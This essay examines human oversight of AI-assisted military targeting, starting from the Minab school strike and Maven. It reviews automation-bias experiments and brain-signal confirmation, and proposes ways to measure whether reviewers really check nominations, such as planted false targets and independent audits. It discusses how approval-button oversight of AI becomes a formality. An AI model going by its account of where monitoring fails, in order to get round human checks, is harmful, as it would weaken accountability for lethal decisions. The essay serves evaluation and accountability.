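On the first day of the war, two Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, a city in southern Iran, killing more than 150 people, including at least 123 children, according to *Pentagon Investigators Say Overreliance on Palantir AI Tech Contributed to U.S. Strike* (Torpey, 2026). Iranian state media reported at least 168 dead children. President Trump at first said, without evidence, that Iran was responsible. A preliminary Pentagon investigation found that the United States had carried out the strike, as NPR confirmed in the interview *New report details airstrike on Iranian school* (WBOI, 2026).

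The school stood on land that had once been part of an Iranian Revolutionary Guards naval compound, and the main US military intelligence database still listed it as a Guards facility. Commercial satellite images show that walls and entrances separated the school from the base by 2017, according to NDTV. A 2018 image shows a football pitch and markings for children's games. A US analyst noticed the changes in 2019 and recorded them, but in a system not connected to the main database.

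Targeting officials reportedly relied on satellite images that were seven years old and did not show the school. This is puzzling, since the pitch and the markings were already visible in 2018. Perhaps the images were older than reported, or nobody looked at them closely.

Whether AI contributed has been in dispute since March. That month, more than 120 House Democrats wrote to the Pentagon to ask whether the military had used Maven to identify the school as a target, according to Air Force Times. Semafor's sources blamed people, not AI. Semafor reported that human reviewers with outdated information would have had little reason to doubt that the site was military unless they compared old and new images. It was unclear whether anyone had asked for such a comparison.

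In September, a Bloomberg investigation cited officials involved in the Pentagon's unreleased review, who said that over-reliance on AI, flawed intelligence and outdated images had contributed to the attack. They also blamed the rush to finalise targets and cuts to the teams that work to protect civilians.

Some staff apparently expected Maven to warn them if its data were out of date or contradictory, according to *Kako je 'veriga ubijanja' za vojaški cilj izbrala šolo*, an account of Bloomberg's findings by the Slovenian news site 24ur. It is not clear why they expected this. Palantir denies responsibility for the data others enter into Maven or for finding gaps in the intelligence, and maintains that there is no evidence its software was to blame. After the strike, the company added functions that re-check the underlying intelligence and look for reasons not to attack. These may well catch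 errors like the one at Minab, but they also give staff a better reason to leave the checking to Maven.

None of this shows that AI chose the school. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) attributes to Bloomberg the claim that Maven recommended the site. But in the Slovenian account, the location went into Maven along with many other potential targets, and Bloomberg did not conclude that AI had selected it. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* also finds no proof that an AI system independently decided to attack. Retired general David Petraeus said in October that he believed a human had made the final decision. He is probably right, but a person making the final decision can still rely too much on software.

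Investigators reportedly found that staff had trusted software to perform a check that it did not perform. If so, their mistaken belief about the AI contributed to the strike, even if an old database entry rather than an algorithm put the school on the list. The public cannot yet test this finding because the Pentagon has not released the underlying report.

It is also not known whether the approval was perfunctory, because nobody has published how long the reviewers looked at the site or what they had on their screens. If they saw only an old image and the label "Guards facility", they could have studied both for an hour and still approved the strike. The school might have been spared if they had seen the date of the image or the analyst's note from 2019, but a reviewer who believes that the software checks for stale data has little reason to ask for either.

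By late October 2026, the Pentagon still had not published its findings. Officials said the inquiry was continuing, but others said it had been all but complete for months, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. Hegseth's advisers had told some staff that they intended to withhold the report until after the November elections at the earliest. A House defence bill would require the Pentagon to give the report to the House Armed Services Committee within 30 days of completing it. This deadline would have little effect while the Pentagon maintains the inquiry is unfinished.

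### Testimony on the approval button

Witnesses discussed human approval before members of Congress on 16 September 2026, at the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission's hearing *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain*. Anna Mysyshyn, director of the Institute for Innovative Governance, testified that an approval button does not demonstrate human control (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). Amanda Klasing of Amnesty International USA and Joe Chapa, an ethics researcher at the University of Massachusetts Boston, spoke about the time and information reviewers need and about auditing their decisions. The commission also entered Abraham's article on Lavender into its record.

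Mysyshyn's argument doesn't depend on what happened in Gaza or Minab. A click produces the same record whether or not the person studied the target. An army that records only the clicks therefore can't find out whether its reviews are real, or show a sceptic that they are.

### How an outsider could tell a formality from a review

To judge whether approval was a formality, it would help to know how long reviewers spent on each target, what share they rejected, what information they saw and what reasons they gave. Armed forces hold these records, so an outsider would normally need help from an inspector, a court or a legislature to see them.

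The easiest thing to measure is the time spent on each target. Variation in that time matters more than the average, because a reviewer who examines targets will take longer over the difficult ones. If almost every decision takes 20 seconds, the reviewer is probably making the same brief check each time. A minimum viewing time would not solve the problem, since a reviewer can leave the image open and look elsewhere. Limiting the number of targets per shift might help more. Human Rights Watch (2026) calls on states to keep the speed and scale of military AI within the cognitive capacities of the people who operate it.

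The rejection rate is more revealing, but only alongside an estimate of how often the machine is wrong. If 10 percent of the names on a list were errors, reviewers who made no mistakes would reject one name in ten. Reviewers who rejected one in a thousand would be missing at least 99 percent of the errors. The same low rate would be no cause for alarm if the list were almost perfect. An inspector could estimate the error rate by examining a random sample in depth, as Israeli intelligence reportedly did with Lavender, and then compare it with the rejection rate. The inspector could also check whether rejected names came back the next day for another officer to approve, in which case the rejections meant little.

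To judge the information shown, an inspector would need to see the reviewer's screen as it was at the moment of approval. The screen should show how old the images are, why the software nominated the target and whether any other record contradicts the label. Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026) reports that a bill introduced in the US House in July 2026 would require commanders to verify AI-generated targets using a non-AI source. The rule is sensible but might not have saved the school in Minab. Checking the site against the military's main database would have met the requirement, and the database would have confirmed the mistaken label. The second source has to be independent of both the software and the data behind the nomination.

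Written reasons are the hardest of the four to fake at scale. A useful reason mentions something specific to the target, such as a vehicle that arrived that morning, and the reviewer records it before the strike. If thousands of approvals carry the same sentence, the reviewers were not giving reasons for each target. Some armed forces may not keep even more basic records. When asked about reported AI-enabled strikes that killed civilians in Iraq in 2024, the US defence department said it could not determine whether AI had been used (Hehir, 2026, *AI Warfare Is Outpacing Our Ability to Control It*). If it can't determine that, it probably can't show why a reviewer agreed with the machine.

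## How the machine's suggestion shapes the click and the brain response

A reviewer with plenty of time and complete records may still accept the machine's suggestion only because they saw it before forming their own judgment. Psychologists can measure this influence on deliberate answers by giving people wrong advice and counting how often they take it. The influence on a brain response is harder to measure, because much of it would take effect before the operator sees the image.

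### Experiments with wrong advice

Cummings and Guerlain, in *The Decision Ladder as an Automation Planning Tool*, studied the problem while the US Navy was designing a Tomahawk missile that operators could redirect in flight. When a new target appeared, an operator would have to decide which missile to send. The researchers trained 64 undergraduates for about an hour and a half, then gave them two such decisions on paper. A table listed the missiles that could still reach the new target and the time left to redirect each one. For one decision, the table also had circles showing a computer's rating of how well each missile suited the target. Half of the students were given intelligence that the computer's formula could not take into account, which made its top choice wrong.

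The circles made the students significantly faster but not significantly more accurate. Students given a wrong recommendation also made more mistakes than those given a right one (p = 0.024). The extra intelligence could have made the problem harder even without the computer's advice, so this is weaker evidence of automation bias than it may seem. The researchers also used a statistical test meant for pairs of related answers, although each student apparently saw only one recommendation. They acknowledge that the result does not establish cause and effect, but it led them to leave the recommendation out of their next prototype, which would only list the available missiles.

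In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024), participants chose whom to attack in a simulated drone mission. They saw eight images for 650 milliseconds each, all marked with a symbol for enemies or for civilians. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and they had to recall whether it had been marked as enemy or civilian. A robot agreed or disagreed, and they could change their answer before deciding whether to fire a missile. The robot had told participants that it could be wrong, but they did not know that its opinions were random.

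When the robot disagreed, the 135 people in the laboratory experiment reversed their answer in 58.3 percent of cases. In a second experiment, with 423 people online, the figure was 67.3 percent. When the robot agreed, people almost never changed their minds. Their decisions to fire or withdraw followed the same pattern.

This deference made them much less accurate. In the trials with a disagreement, the laboratory group's accuracy fell from 72.1 to 53.8 percent, and the online group's fell from 65.0 to 41.3 percent. The online group ended up below the 50 percent expected from guessing because its first answers were mostly right, and participants reversed many of them. If the online participants had always deferred, they would have been right in only 35 percent of these trials.

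The robot disagreed with participants half the time, but that didn't necessarily show them it was unreliable. A perfect robot would also disagree half the time with someone who was guessing, and many participants weren't sure they were doing better than that. Their average confidence was about 55 on a scale from 0 to 100, and nobody told them which answers had been right. Reviewers of military targets often don't find out which of their decisions were right either.

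The effect didn't depend on the machine having a face or a voice. In the online experiment, people deferred to a talking humanoid robot in 67.9 percent of disagreements and to a plain machine that displayed its verdict in a text box in 65.1 percent.

Deference was weaker in a larger study. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile. Participants then received advice from an AI or a human analyst that was randomly right or wrong. They changed their answers after 23 percent of the recommendations. About half of the recommendations would have matched the first answer, so people probably changed their answers in a little under half of the disagreements.

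These respondents also did little better than guessing in practice, averaging 2.65 images right out of five when guessing would give 2.5. Someone who can hardly tell the aircraft apart has little reason to stand by a first answer, so the study is a poor guide to how a trained analyst would behave.

### Military cadets

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) reports the same experiment, run in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. It compares them with 702 respondents from the nine-country study who had also attended university and were no older than 25. On the easier images, the cadets followed wrong advice from the AI in 3.9 percent of trials and the civilians in 9.0 percent.

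These percentages understate how often bad advice succeeded, because the totals also include trials in which the advice was good. In a statistical model restricted to wrong advice, the rates were 8.3 percent for cadets and 18.2 percent for civilians. The model adjusts for skill at the task, which is important because the cadets got 77 percent of the practice images right and the civilians only 52 percent.

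Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and training with AI may explain the difference, but they say they can't prove it. The civilians answered in 2022, before ChatGPT became widely known, and the cadets answered three years later. The cadets were also students who took the survey for a little course credit. Horowitz told Defense One (2026) that the cadets' training was "probably not representative of the average military right now".

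The study also reports a high rate of algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject a machine's advice even when it is good. Cadets supposedly rejected correct advice in 44.4 percent of trials, and civilians in 45.1 percent. These rates are probably a poor measure of distrust. Kahn and colleagues say the analysis covers cases in which the AI contradicted the first answer, but it includes too many trials for that. With 236 cadets, five easier images each and AI advice on four-ninths of them, there would be about 524 trials with AI advice, and the analysis includes 516. It therefore seems to count cadets as rejecting good advice even when they had been right from the start and the AI agreed.

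### Time pressure and trust

Giving reviewers more time may not prevent deference. Holbrook and colleagues found strong deference even though their participants could look at the returning image for as long as they liked. The symbols had gone by too quickly for participants to be certain, and extra time could not bring back the missing information.

Horowitz and Kahn found that people changed their answers about three percentage points more often on the harder images. But people had less time to view those images, seven seconds instead of ten, and could see less of the aircraft, so either could explain the increase. Cummings, Boussemart and colleagues tested time pressure more directly in a missile-strike planning task (*Effects of Time Pressure on the Use of an Automated Decision Support*). People used the automation significantly more often when time was short, but did not significantly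 change how they solved the problem. Using a computer's help more often is different from accepting its answer without checking it, so this is only limited evidence that time pressure causes automation bias.

The evidence on trust is clearer. In the drone experiments, participants who rated the robot as more intelligent were more likely to defer to it, and those who deferred had been less confident in their first answer than those who did not. In the nine-country study, people with a perfect practice score changed their answers after AI advice 18 percent of the time, compared with more than 25 percent for those who got every practice image wrong. Self-confidence can therefore protect a reviewer, but it is useful only if the reviewer is good at the task.

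Knowing about AI had a less straightforward effect. Horowitz and Kahn estimate that people with the least knowledge and experience of AI changed their answers 20 percent of the time, those in the middle 25 percent, and those with the most 16 percent. A short introductory course might move a wary beginner towards the middle group, which changed its answers most often. Lancaster University's *Why relying on AI may lead to poor decision making*, which describes an experiment with real and synthetic faces, reports that AI guidance may more easily mislead people who view the technology positively.

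A description of the adviser can create trust too. The cadets changed their answers almost twice as often when told the adviser had "undergone extensive testing and training" as when told it was still in testing. The advice was equally likely to be wrong in both cases, though the extra trust would have been sensible if the description had been accurate. Lavender's reported accuracy of 90 percent could have had a similar effect on its reviewers.

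Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review that found more automation bias with consistently accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varied. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, from the Georgetown University think tank CSET, concludes that interface design contributes to the bias even among highly trained pilots.

### When people resist the machine

Some of what looks like automation bias in these results may be ordinary deference to a colleague who seems to know better. In the nine-country study, people changed their answers most often for a human analyst described as having extensive training, and less often for an AI with the same description. They preferred the AI only when both were still in training.

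The content of the advice also matters. Holbrook and colleagues found that people who first said "civilians" were less likely to reverse their answer than people who first said "enemies". Participants were reluctant to kill, even in a simulation. This is encouraging, but they had just seen a reminder that mistakes could kill children, and nobody was pressing them to produce more targets.

Rejecting the machine's output can also be fatal. In 1988, the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification. By contrast, Horowitz and Kahn recount two accidents in 2003 in which Patriot air-defence missiles killed three people, partly because the system misidentified aircraft and its operators habitually relied on the automatic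 settings. An army that simply taught its reviewers to distrust software would risk more mistakes like the Vincennes crew's.

### How the machine can influence a brain response

The P300 occurs too early to be affected by the second thoughts that led people to defer to the robot. But software can still influence it before the image appears, or through the image itself.

The operator first has to learn what to look for. In *Exploring EEG for Object Detection and Retrieval* (Mohedano, Salvador and colleagues, 2015), eight volunteers read a description of an object and saw four example pictures, then viewed 1,000 images, 50 of which contained the object. One object was the logo of London's Metropolitan Police. The highest-scoring images suggested that viewers were also responding to the setting, such as a policeman or someone in a dark vest. If software chose the example pictures for a military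 operator, the operator could learn the software's mistaken associations. For example, an operator shown launchers only beside fuel trucks may respond to a fuel truck.

When software selects and crops the images, the operator can respond only to what it shows. Mohedano and colleagues describe earlier work on finding aeroplanes in satellite pictures, which enlarged one small region and reduced the contrast of everything around it. This makes the viewer look at the right place but makes the aeroplane's surroundings harder to see.

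A visible mark, such as the yellow box that Maven draws around an object, could strengthen the P300 by drawing attention to the object, but it could also weaken the P300 by warning the operator that a target may be there, which makes the target less surprising. None of the experiments by Marathe, Ries, Mohedano, Ma and their colleagues compared brain responses with and without such a mark. DARPA's operators watched images that software had selected, but DARPA's published figures don't show how they would have responded to the same images without knowing this. The size and even the direction of the effect in a military task are therefore uncertain.

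Expectations could also come from experience with the images. Three of the eight volunteers in Mohedano's experiment had worked on the project and knew the pictures well. The classifier performed significantly better on their responses than on those of the other five. The researchers point out that these three may have tried harder, but familiarity probably helped. An operator who has spent months watching one program's nominations would know what it tends to pick, including its usual mistakes.

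Finally, software can influence the brain-response classifier through the labels used to calibrate it. Ma and colleagues sorted their artificial faces into groups such as old and young, and used an image-recognition model to check the sorting. The model's AUC was 0.997 for separating men from women, but only 0.816 for age. The brain-response classifier also performed worst on age. Age may be harder to see in a face, but some labels may also have been doubtful, in which case the benchmark would count a volunteer's reasonable disagreement with a label as an error.

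The consequences would be worse if a targeting program supplied the labels used to calibrate its own human check. Suppose it labels a water truck as a launcher, and the operator's brain responds as it would to any ordinary vehicle. Calibration would train the computer to read that response as a sign of a launcher. With enough labels like this, the computer would learn to report agreement when the operator had seen nothing special.

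Much of the protection that a brain response offers doesn't require electrodes. Participants in the drone experiments answered once before the robot gave its answer, and this first answer was more accurate than the one they gave after the robot gave a different one. An army could record each reviewer's verdict before showing the software's, and require a reason for any change. This only works if the reviewer doesn't already know the software's verdict, and they do know it when the queue contains only images the software nominated.

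A neural flag adds another suggestion, since the person reviewing the image may know that software picked it and that a colleague's brain responded to it. People in the nine-country study deferred most to a well-trained human analyst, so reviewers could find the label "confirmed by an analyst" more persuasive than "detected by AI", even if the analyst had seen the image for only a tenth of a second.

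### Rare targets and lists full of targets

Prevalence, the share of items shown that really are targets, affects both methods. The P300 is usually larger when targets are rare. Targets made up only 5 percent of the images that Mohedano and colleagues used, but Ma and colleagues found a clear average response when the share was 29 percent. Neither experiment varied the share, so neither shows how quickly the response weakens as targets become more common.

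Targets could be far more common than this in a list of nominations. If 90 of 100 nominated objects are real targets, wrong nominations are the rare items. If part of the brain response reflects surprise, as Marathe and colleagues suspected, it might be stronger for the ten mistakes than for the 90 targets, and the computer might classify the mistakes as confirmed targets. A classifier tested on rare targets may therefore not work on such a list.

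The designer can make targets rare again by adding ordinary images. For 90 targets to make up 5 percent of the stream, it would need 1,800 images, 1,700 of them added. At five images a second, the stream would last six minutes instead of 20 seconds, which is tolerable. The computer has a record of which images were added, so it can ignore any response to them.

Padding also makes operators miss more of the targets, because people tend to overlook rare things more often than common ones when searching. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect. Padding also does little to expose wrong nominations. A man with a shovel stands out among hundreds of pictures of empty ground, and the army's classifier had the most trouble with this sort of image.

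The low-prevalence effect also makes it harder to review a list by clicking. A conscientious reviewer is searching for errors, which become rarer as the software improves. If one nomination in ten is wrong, the reviewer rejects often enough to stay alert, but if only one in a thousand is wrong, hours may pass without a reason to reject anything, and the reviewer may then miss the error when it appears.

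Adding non-targets to the list in the same proportion as in the brain stream would be impractical, since 1,700 extra images at 20 seconds each would take more than nine hours. But even ten known non-targets in every hundred items would be useful. If a reviewer approved a picture of an empty field, that would show their approvals meant nothing. More frequent errors in the list might also keep reviewers looking at the images.

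The operator could instead respond to wrong nominations, which are rare on a good list and would therefore suit the P300. But a missing response would then count as approval, so an operator who fell asleep would approve the entire list.

### What happens when attention fails

If the operator has to recognise each target, inattention seems to be safer with a brain response than with a button. A distracted reviewer can keep clicking "accept", whereas a distracted operator should produce few P300s, so the computer should confirm few targets. This advantage depends on the threshold.

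The bell-curve model used earlier for classifier accuracy gives a rough idea of how much. Suppose an inattentive operator responds to every image, target or not, as an attentive operator responds to a non-target. The computer would then confirm every kind of image at its usual false-alarm rate. The table compares the army's best classifier (AUC 0.97) with the one from the face experiment (AUC 0.81).

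| Threshold | AUC 0.97: targets confirmed with attention | AUC 0.97: all images confirmed without attention | AUC 0.81: targets confirmed with attention | AUC 0.81: all images confirmed without attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confirms 1 percent of non-targets | 63% | 1% | 14% | 1% |
| Halfway between the averages | 91% | 9% | 73% | 27% |
| Confirms 95 percent of targets | 95% | 16% | 95% | 66% |

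An inattentive operator confirms almost nothing when the threshold is strict, but is counted as confirming two-thirds of everything on the screen when the threshold is low and the less accurate classifier is used. That is better than a reviewer approving the whole list, but it is still not safe.

The remaining confirmations would also be no evidence that the targets were valid. If 10 percent of the nominations were wrong, about 10 percent of the confirmed ones would be wrong too, because the computer would be confirming them at random. Inattention would reduce the number of attacks without making each attack more likely to be justified.

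The model's results are probably too favorable because they are based on the assumption that a tired or distracted brain produces the same background signal as an alert one. In practice, blinks, movements and drowsiness change the recording, and a classifier trained only on alert operators could score such signals too high or too low. An operator can also be attentive to the wrong thing. For example, a dog running into the street may evoke a strong response from a soldier who has stopped looking for gunmen.

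Ranking the images removes the protection entirely. The computer in the vehicle simulator would return its top three images even if the operator had closed his eyes, and a weapon that fired at the highest-scoring image would fire even if nobody was looking.

What the system does when the operator gives no answer matters as much as whether the operator answers with a button or a brain signal. Cummings and Guerlain use a scale of ten levels of automation. At level 5, the computer carries out its suggestion if the human approves. At level 6, the computer carries it out automatically unless the human vetoes it within a limited time. If the operator faints, the attacks stop at level 5 but all go ahead at level 6. A button therefore protects against complete inattention as long as the system requires a click for every approval. It does not protect against a reviewer who clicks without paying attention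 to the target, and a brain response with a strict threshold would help in that case.

Confirming nothing can also get people killed when the system is meant to warn soldiers of an attack. DARPA's warning system discards images that evoke no P300, so if the operator is inattentive, it could discard an image of an approaching gunman and fail to warn everyone who relies on it. After a few missed threats, a commander would have good reason to lower the threshold, which would remove most of the protection against an inattentive operator.

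## How much each check adds to the machine's list

A check improves a target list only if it stops wrong nominations more often than right ones. A simple measure of its contribution is the share of right nominations it approves (the hit rate) minus the share of wrong ones it approves (the false-approval rate). A check that approves 95 percent of the right nominations and 20 percent of the wrong ones contributes 75 percentage points. Someone who approves everything contributes nothing, because both rates are 100 percent. Someone who tosses a coin also contributes nothing, because both rates are 50 percent. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* uses the same subtraction, under the name "corrected hit rate", to score how well people watch for an uncommon pair of letters.

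The ratio of the two rates determines how much an approval should change anyone's mind:

odds that an approved nomination is right = odds before the check × (hit rate ÷ false-approval rate)

Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study decisions under uncertainty, separates two reasons why a reviewer might let errors through. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies it to people who oversee AI. Sensitivity is how well a person can detect errors, and response bias is their tendency to report an error, given the evidence they perceive. For a reviewer of targets, reporting an error means rejecting the nomination.

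A reviewer who can't recognise errors and one who is reluctant to reject anything may both approve nearly the whole list, but they need different remedies. A commander can counter reluctance by telling reviewers to reject anything doubtful. That instruction doesn't help reviewers whose screens show no difference between right and wrong nominations. If they rejected a tenth of the list at random, they would remove about a tenth of the right nominations along with a tenth of the wrong ones.

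*Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) argues that the machine's recommendation of a match changes how much evidence an analyst considers sufficient, and therefore which errors the analyst makes. It contrasts this with tools that help analysts test hypotheses, which leave that threshold about where it would be without AI.

According to *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026), sensitivity requires that the relevant information be available and that the overseer notice it and interpret it correctly. If the reviewers of the Minab school had no access to the analyst's note from 2019, the first condition was not met.

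### An invented list of 1,000 nominations

In this invented example, software nominates 1,000 targets, 100 of which are wrong. A reviewer who approves them all passes on all 100 errors.

An operator then views the same nominations while a computer reads the operator's brain responses. This check passes 85 percent of the right nominations and 10 percent of the wrong ones, leaving 765 real targets and 10 errors. Errors fall from 10 percent of the list to 1.3 percent of the 775 approvals, but the check discards 135 real targets along with the other 90 errors.

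Information theory measures the gain in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. Someone who knows only that one nomination in ten is wrong starts with this much uncertainty about each:

−0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1 = 0.47 bits

Learning the verdict removes an average of 0.17 bits of uncertainty about whether a nomination is right, a little over a third of the total. Most of the remaining uncertainty is about the rejected nominations. It is only 0.10 bits after an approval but 0.97 after a rejection, almost that of a coin toss, because 135 of the 225 rejected nominations were right.

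The table adds three variations. In the first, a brief human check catches only ten obvious errors. In the second, the brain reading is only as accurate as the best classifier in the face experiment (AUC 0.81), with the threshold set to keep 85 percent of the real targets. In the third, the wrong nominations look exactly like the right ones.

| Check | Right nominations approved | Wrong nominations approved | Errors in approved list | Contribution (points) | Bits removed |
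|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approve everything | 900 | 100 | 10% | 0 | 0 |
| Brief human check | 900 | 90 | 9.1% | 10 | 0.03 |
| Neural reading | 765 | 10 | 1.3% | 75 | 0.17 |
| Less accurate neural reading | 765 | 42 | 5.2% | 43 | 0.06 |
| Neural reading, errors look right | 765 | 85 | 10% | 0 | 0 |

The example favors the neural reading because it compares an attentive operator with a reviewer who examines little or nothing. In the army experiment, volunteers who pressed a button missed an estimated 4 percent or so of targets and wrongly accepted about the same share of non-targets. At those rates, they would approve 864 correct nominations and 4 wrong ones. The estimated error rates may be too low because they may include many easy images, but a person who looks at the picture and presses a button could plausibly do as well as the brain reading or better.

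Contribution also weights the two kinds of mistake equally. A check that passes 95 percent of right nominations and 20 percent of wrong ones has the same score as the neural reading, 75 points, but it would approve 90 more real targets and ten more errors. Whether that is an improvement depends on what the targets are worth and who would die in the ten mistaken attacks, and the score includes neither.

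### When wrong nominations look right

A civilian may carry a phone that used to belong to a militant. The software tracks the phone and nominates him. On camera he looks like any other man on the list, so the operator's brain responds to him in the same way. If all the wrong nominations are like this one, 85 percent of them pass the check, the same share as for the right ones. Of the 1,000 nominations, 850 pass and 85 of those are wrong, so the error rate is still 10 percent.

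The reading removes 15 errors, the same number that discarding 150 nominations at random would remove, though this could look like a benefit in an army's statistics. A stricter threshold would shrink both groups in the same proportion. Better electrodes wouldn't help either, because the mistake is in the record that connects the phone to its owner, not in the picture.

A reviewer who approves targets with a button can catch this error if the file shows that the phone changed hands and the reviewer has time to read it. This is the main advantage of deliberate review. A reviewer who sees only the picture, or never opens the file, adds as little as the brain reading does.

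### Time

At the 20 seconds per review reported for Lavender, reviewing 1,000 nominations takes 5.6 hours. A brain reading requires targets to be rare, so suppose the nominations make up one in twenty of the images in a stream. The stream then contains 20,000 images and takes about 67 minutes at five images a second, a fifth of the time needed for the Lavender reviews.

Filler images take up nearly all of those 67 minutes. The total time works out to four seconds per nomination, so a reviewer who looked at each nominated picture for four seconds and pressed a button would finish just as soon, without an electrode cap or calibration. The time saved therefore comes from judging each picture quickly and skipping the file.

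Using the brain response only as a neural flag saves almost no time. The reading flags 775 nominations, and reviewing those at 20 seconds each takes another 4.3 hours. The whole process takes about eight minutes less than reviewing all 1,000 by hand. A neural flag saved so much time in the satellite search by Mathan and colleagues because most of the tiles contained nothing of interest. This list is already 90 percent targets, so there is little to filter out.

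Reviewers would also need breaks under both methods. *Neurophysiological Vigilance Characterisation and Assessment* cites a study in which people's detection of targets fell by 15 percent within 30 minutes of starting a monotonous task.

### Planted false nominations

An army can measure false approvals directly by adding nominations that it knows to be wrong and counting how many are approved. Many airports already test security officers in a similar way, because officers almost never see a real bomb. Threat image projection software inserts pre-recorded X-ray images of weapons into the images of passengers' bags and records whether the officer notices. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) report in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* that at many airports, officers who find too few have to retrain and pass a test before they return to screening.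 At the airport they studied, officers found 88 percent of the weapons in the inserted images.

The planted threats can also look fake, so an officer who learns to recognise the fakes can score well and still miss a real bomb. When 51 officers rated a sample of 600 images, they found a flaw in about a third, after a correction for how the researchers had drawn the sample. In some images, the weapon seemed to pass through another object, such as the heel of a shoe. In others, it lay where no terrorist would hide it, such as on top of a small purse. The problem affected 65 percent of images with loose items in a tray and 8 percent of those with a bag.

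For a target list, the planted items would be errors that the reviewer should reject. Planting an empty field would catch a reviewer who approves everything, but not one who looks at the picture and ignores the file. Good plants would copy the software's actual mistakes, such as a civilian with a militant's phone or a former barracks that is now a school, and each would need a complete and believable file. Otherwise the test can badly understate false approvals. If half of the 100 errors in the invented list looked wrong and half looked right, the neural reading would pass nearly half of them, but a test that used only errors that look wrong would put its false-approval rate at 10 percent.

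The army would have to remove every planted nomination after the reviewer answered and before anyone could order a strike. A neural trigger leaves no step between the answer and the shot, so the test would be safe only with the weapon disconnected.

Measuring one reviewer takes many planted false nominations. If a reviewer approves 5 out of 50, the reviewer's actual false-approval rate could easily be anywhere from 4 to 21 percent. The test also needs some nominations known to be correct, since a reviewer who rejected everything would otherwise get a perfect score.

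In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) gave education experts identical student work with a deliberately wrong score labelled as coming from either a person or an AI. The more than 1,300 teachers who took part were less likely to correct an unfairly harsh score if they believed it came from an AI, according to Monash University's *AI blind spot*. The researchers assigned the labels at random, so they could separate the effect of the label from the difficulty of the error. An army could do the same by randomly attributing its planted nominations to software or an analyst.

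The timing of the plants may matter too. In *Bias in the Loop*, 2,784 people checked figures that an AI had extracted from companies' emissions reports. The researchers made the figures in the first three tables either all correct or all wrong, to test whether early impressions of the AI affect later checks. An army that put several plants at the start of a shift might make its reviewers more careful than usual, and so overestimate how well they normally check.

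### Rejection rates and slow independent review

Rejection rates are much easier to collect than results from planted errors. A rate far below the list's error rate shows that the check is poor, but a high rate does not show that it is good. In the invented example, the neural reading rejects 22.5 percent of the list when it works well and 15 percent when it contributes nothing, both above the error rate of 10 percent. If a commander ordered reviewers to reject at least one nomination in ten, they could comply by rejecting at random.

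To find out whether reviewers rejected the right nominations, someone has to examine individual cases. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends auditing a sample of the decisions in which a person agreed with the machine. An army could go further by giving a second team a random sample of both approvals and rejections, with the complete files but not the verdicts of the software or the first reviewer.

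Reviewing 200 cases at two hours each would take 400 working hours, which is manageable. But if 10 percent of the list is wrong, the sample would contain only about 20 errors. If the first reviewer had approved ten of them, the true false-approval rate could be anywhere from 30 to 70 percent. The second team can also be wrong, especially if it relies on the same records as the software.

Experiments outside the military suggest that independent judgments improve accuracy overall, but not when the machine is wrong. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) combined ten datasets on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and spotting deepfakes. It compared people who received an AI's advice with a procedure in which a person and an AI judge each case separately and a second person breaks any tie. The independent procedure was 4.45 percentage points more accurate overall, but about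 12 points less accurate when the AI was wrong.

The independent procedure did better mainly because the AI was right 77 percent of the time and independent tiebreakers agreed with it more often than people who were shown its advice. People who disagreed with the AI's advice adopted it in 34 percent of cases when it was right and 20 percent when it was wrong. Tiebreakers sided with the AI in 71 percent of cases when it was right and 53 percent when it was wrong. The contributions, measured here as the gap between the two rates, are 14 and 18 points, so neither group was good at telling the AI's right answers from its wrong ones. Berger and colleagues found that people and AI tended to make mistakes on the same cases, so a second team that never sees the software's verdict may still share its errors.

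This is a serious drawback for target lists, where false approvals kill people who should not be targets. It is a reason to use independent review to measure the first check rather than rely on a second opinion to correct it.

Another approach is to hide the software's verdict from some reviewers at random and compare their decisions with those of reviewers who see it. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024) applies this comparison to judges who set bail with and without recommendations based on a risk score. The recommendations did not significantly improve the judges' decisions. The comparison also let the researchers examine whether judges overrode the score in the right cases, after allowing for how often they would have disagreed with it without seeing it.

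A court can find out whether someone it released later committed misconduct, but an army often gets no such feedback on its targeting decisions. The comparison would therefore still depend on the slow review or on planted cases for the correct answers.

Whatever the method, secret results are of little use to outsiders. Laux (2023), in *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence*, argues that institutions should test how well human overseers perform and publish the results, which the European Union's draft AI Act did not require. In his terms, people have "counterfactual influence" if their involvement could have changed an AI system's initial output. Even a reviewer who approves everything has this influence in principle, because he could have clicked "reject". Only measurement shows whether reviewers ever reject targets, and whether they reject the right ones.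 An army could publish hit rates and false-approval rates without revealing any targets.

### Brain signals as a test of attention

A more modest use of brain recordings would be to detect only lapses of attention, while the reviewer still decides by clicking. A wrong reading would then lead to a second review or an unnecessary break.

Karimi-Rouzbahani, Woolgar and Rich (2021), in *Neural signatures of vigilance decrements predict behavioural errors before they occur*, tested how well a computer can predict lapses in attention. Participants watched dots move towards an object and pressed a button if a dot did not turn away. When half of the relevant dots required a response, people's miss rate settled at about 17 percent. When only 6 percent did, the miss rate climbed during the session and reached 76 percent in the last block. That final figure is uncertain because each block had only two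 such dots.

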